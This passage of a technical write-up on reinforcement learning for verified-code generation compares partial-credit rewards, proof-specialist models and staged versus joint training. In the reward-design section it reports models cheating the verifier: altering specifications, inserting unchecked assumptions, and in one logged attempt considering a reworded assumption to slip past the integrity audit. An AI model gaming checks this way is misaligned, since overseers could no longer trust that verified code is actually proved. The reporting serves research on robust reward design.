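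The last row shows that very easy specifications waste as many groups as very hard ones. In the running example, the weak specification has a proof probability of 0.95 and the strong one 0.30, so moving the writer from the weak one to the strong one would reduce the share of groups without a signal from 66% to 6%. Decoupling makes the problem worse only when it leads to specifications that the prover can almost never prove.

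Such low success rates occur early in training. In Tan's first Dafny run, the verified reward started at 2.2%. Even if all of that reward had come from verified files, at least 83% of groups of eight attempts would have contained no success.

The formula is also optimistic when specifications differ in difficulty. Suppose the prover never succeeds on half of them and succeeds 10% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 5%, but eight attempts now leave 72% of groups without a signal. Extra attempts don't help with the half the prover never proves, which might include false specifications.

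A trainer can instead use dynamic sampling, which discards groups without a signal and draws new prompts until it has enough useful groups. At a 5% success rate, collecting 256 useful groups of eight attempts takes about 6,100 proof attempts. The discarded groups are mostly from the hardest specifications, so the prover gets the least practice on those.

When every proof in a group fails, the prover learns nothing, but with decoupled credit the writer can still learn from the quality scores. With the verification gate that Huang and colleagues use, the writer also learns nothing from such a group if all eight files compile and none is vacuous, no matter how much the specifications differ in quality.

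### How much partial credit helps

One remedy is to give partial credit, so that failed outputs can receive different rewards. Wang and colleagues measured how many more groups have a signal under such a reward, although their models wrote specifications and implementations, not proofs. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt and scored them with AUXSPEC's staged reward, which gives some credit to outputs that fail a later check. They then rescored the same outputs with a binary reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise. The table covers the groups in which the model wrote a new specification.

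| | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8,346 | 7,461 |
| Signal under the staged reward | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Signal under the binary reward | 59.4% | 50.9% |
| No output passed every check | 37% | 47% |
| Signal under the staged reward when no output passed | 87.9% | 86.2% |

The staged reward produced a signal in most of the groups where the binary reward would have produced none. Both rewards were applied to the same outputs, so the comparison does not show how well a model would have learned from the binary reward.

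The figures also confirm that tasks vary widely in difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the 27B model passed on 18.7% of single attempts at held-out problems. If it had the same chance of passing every training problem, all 16 attempts would have failed in less than 4% of groups. Instead, all 16 failed in 37% of groups, even though the model improved during training.

Groups in which every output passed were rare for specifications but common for implementations. By subtraction, about 34% of the 27B model's implementation groups provided no training signal under the binary reward because all 16 outputs passed.

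### A reward for unfinished proofs

Ma and colleagues award partial credit for proofs in verified code. They give the model the specification, so their experiments test remedies for sparse proof reward and do not measure the cost of decoupling.

When a verifier rejects a file, it reports which proof obligations failed. An obligation is a single fact that the verifier has to establish, for example that a postcondition holds or that an array index is in range. Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five categories and count how many of each the task requires before the model starts. If category c has N_c obligations and a submission fails e_c of them, the submission's score for the category is

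r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task uses. When the model writes both the program and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and one termination check, and a submission fails only one postcondition. Its ratio is (1 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.8, where a binary reward would give 0. (A file that doesn't compile reports no failed obligations, so Ma and colleagues set its ratio to 0.)

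The weights keep easy obligations from counting too much. When the weights were equal, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case.

When the task is only to fill in missing annotations, the reward can also use hidden facts from a reference proof. Many of these facts follow from the program and specification alone, so the model would get credit for them even if it added no annotations. Ma and colleagues filter them out, which removes about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench. Most DafnyBench tasks then have no hidden facts left, so the extra credit mainly helps with harder tasks.

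The full score adds a bonus of 2 for a complete proof and subtracts penalties for cheating.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies, with the specification and proof intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something that it should prove | −2 or lower |

An integrity audit determines which penalties apply. It compares the content of each specification clause with the original, ignoring layout, and searches for new assumptions, axioms and other ways of skipping a proof. Early in training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the 35B model, the rate later fell to nearly zero.

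In one logged attempt, no program could satisfy the specification. The model worked this out and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that every obligation held. The audit rejected the file, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. This part of the audit checks against a list of forbidden constructs, so it could miss a workaround that isn't on the list.

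### Training a proof specialist first

Ma and colleagues also train in two stages. They first train a model only to write missing proof annotations, then freeze it. They then train a second model, the agent, to write both programs and proofs. The environment scores each of the agent's submissions twice, once as written and once with annotations from the first model, and keeps the higher score. A correct program can therefore earn the full reward even if the agent can't finish its proof.

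The next table shows how the 35B model did on 124 held-out DafnyBench problems that required both a program and a proof.

| Training | Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Supervised training on reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Binary reward, with specialist | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, without specialist | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with specialist | 93.5% |

With a specialist in both runs, partial credit added 22.5 percentage points over the binary reward. The specialist added 4.8 points, or six problems. For each run, Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on these same held-out problems, so luck in choosing the checkpoint could explain part of the six-problem gap.

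The specialist's contribution varied with model size. It made almost no difference at 1.7B and 4B. It added 4.9 points at 8B but only 1.6 at 14B. On SWE-Proof, which has longer specifications, it raised the 35B model's result from 87.5% to 100%. Smaller specialists proved almost nothing on that benchmark, and adding them had no clear effect.

The specialist must be trained in its own run before the agent can start training with it, which adds considerable time. One step with the 35B model took about an hour on 32 A100 GPUs, and the main runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each run took about a week and roughly 3,500 to 5,900 GPU-hours.

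Training keeps the higher of the two scores, so a poor suggestion never lowers the agent's reward. Ma and colleagues point out that without this rule, training would push the agent toward programs that an unhelpful specialist can easily annotate. Even with the rule, the agent gains by writing programs that the specialist can finish. This is harmless only because every verified program meets a fixed specification.

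Other remedies for sparse proof reward don't need a second model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual proof steps and reports steadier gains than with a pass-or-fail reward, with no increase in training cost.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) trains one model both to break a theorem into lemmas and to prove them. Decompositions get a score between 0 and 1, while proofs only pass or fail. When the two objectives were simply merged, decomposition dominated training and the model stopped improving at proofs. *Goedel-Code-Prover* prevents this by using supervised training on successful proofs for the proving task. Proof training could stall in a similar way in a model that writes both specifications and proofs, even with separate credit, if the specification groups nearly always have a signal and the proof groups rarely do.

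### Reusing frozen specifications

Staged training can also save work, because the trainer has to score a frozen specification only once unless the program or tests change. Joint training produces a new specification with every proof attempt, and the trainer has to score each one.

Suppose the trainer scores 2,048 specifications, freezes 256 of them, and has the prover go through the frozen set ten times, making eight attempts at each specification per pass. This gives 20,480 proof attempts. Joint training would have had to write and score 20,480 specifications to get the same number. The trainer can safely reuse a specification because it is only part of the prover's prompt, but the prover still has to generate new proofs on each pass, since GRPO needs samples from a recent version of the policy. The writer can't reuse specifications in this way, because its own updates need newly written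 ones.

However, if specifications are reused for too long while the writer improves, the prover keeps training on older, weaker ones. In the `Max` example, the prover might rarely have to show that the result is an element of the array, and so be poorly prepared when the writer starts to require this.

The available evidence concerns much larger mismatches. Ma and colleagues describe a specialist model trained on one language that returned a file that did not parse when given a program in another. After learning to repair Dafny annotations, their 35B model succeeded on 76.7% of held-out DafnyBench tasks but only 13.1% of Verus tasks (up from 9.5% before training). The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the language mismatch may not explain the whole gap.

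AUXSPEC avoids a related mismatch in its repair tasks, where the model has to correct a failed output. Wang and colleagues build these tasks from the current model's own failures and use them for 40% of each training batch. Staged training could do something similar by replacing part of the prover's frozen set every few steps with recent output from the writer. The trainer should choose replacements by age and quality score, not by whether the prover succeeded.

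### A comparison at equal budget

No public study appears to compare joint and staged training in verified code at equal budget. In a related setting, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5B model on writing programs alone, on writing unit tests alone, or on both. On the programming benchmark TACO, the model trained on both scored 12.31, compared with 11.16 for programs alone and 7.85 for tests alone. When each model used its own tests to choose among its solutions, the model trained on both scored 20.52, compared with 11.92 for programs alone and 15.35 for tests alone.

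Training on both tasks clearly helped there, but the runs may not have had equal budgets. "Decoupled" training there means training on one task at a time, so the result does not show what happens when one model learns both tasks with separate credit.

*V₁* (2026) trains models both to write solutions to coding problems and to check them, and it gives the baseline and the combined method the same budget of eight rollouts per problem. The baseline uses all eight for solutions, while the combined method uses four for solutions and four for checking. Training the baseline for longer with fewer rollouts did not improve it, which suggests that the combined method's gain came from learning to check solutions.

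A similar experiment in verified code would need to separate three changes that often come together: the sampling plan, the credit assignment and the number of models. Four training runs could do this, each with eight proof attempts per prompt:

1. One model writes eight complete files, with joint credit.
2. One model writes four specifications and two proofs of each, with joint credit.
3. The same as run 2, but with decoupled credit.
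4. The same as run 3, but with separate models for specifications and proofs.

Comparing runs 1 and 2 shows the effect of the sampling plan, runs 2 and 3 the effect of decoupled credit, and runs 3 and 4 the effect of separate weights. All four should start from the same fine-tuned model, use the same programs and quality score, and stop at the same total cost, including idle GPU time, verifier time and any judge calls. Counting only samples could hide a large difference in cost, because proofs of stronger specifications may be longer and take more time to check.

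The main result should be the average quality of what each system delivers, measured with hidden tests, with every unverified file scored as zero. Each prover should also attempt a common set of frozen specifications, to show whether a higher verification rate comes from better proofs. Researchers should plot these results against cost over the whole run, because decoupled training could trail joint training at first, while the prover struggles with stronger specifications, and overtake it later.

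Huang and colleagues used about 360 GPU-hours to train their 1.5B model. At that rate, training four versions with three random seeds each would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, a little over a third more than their four published runs combined.
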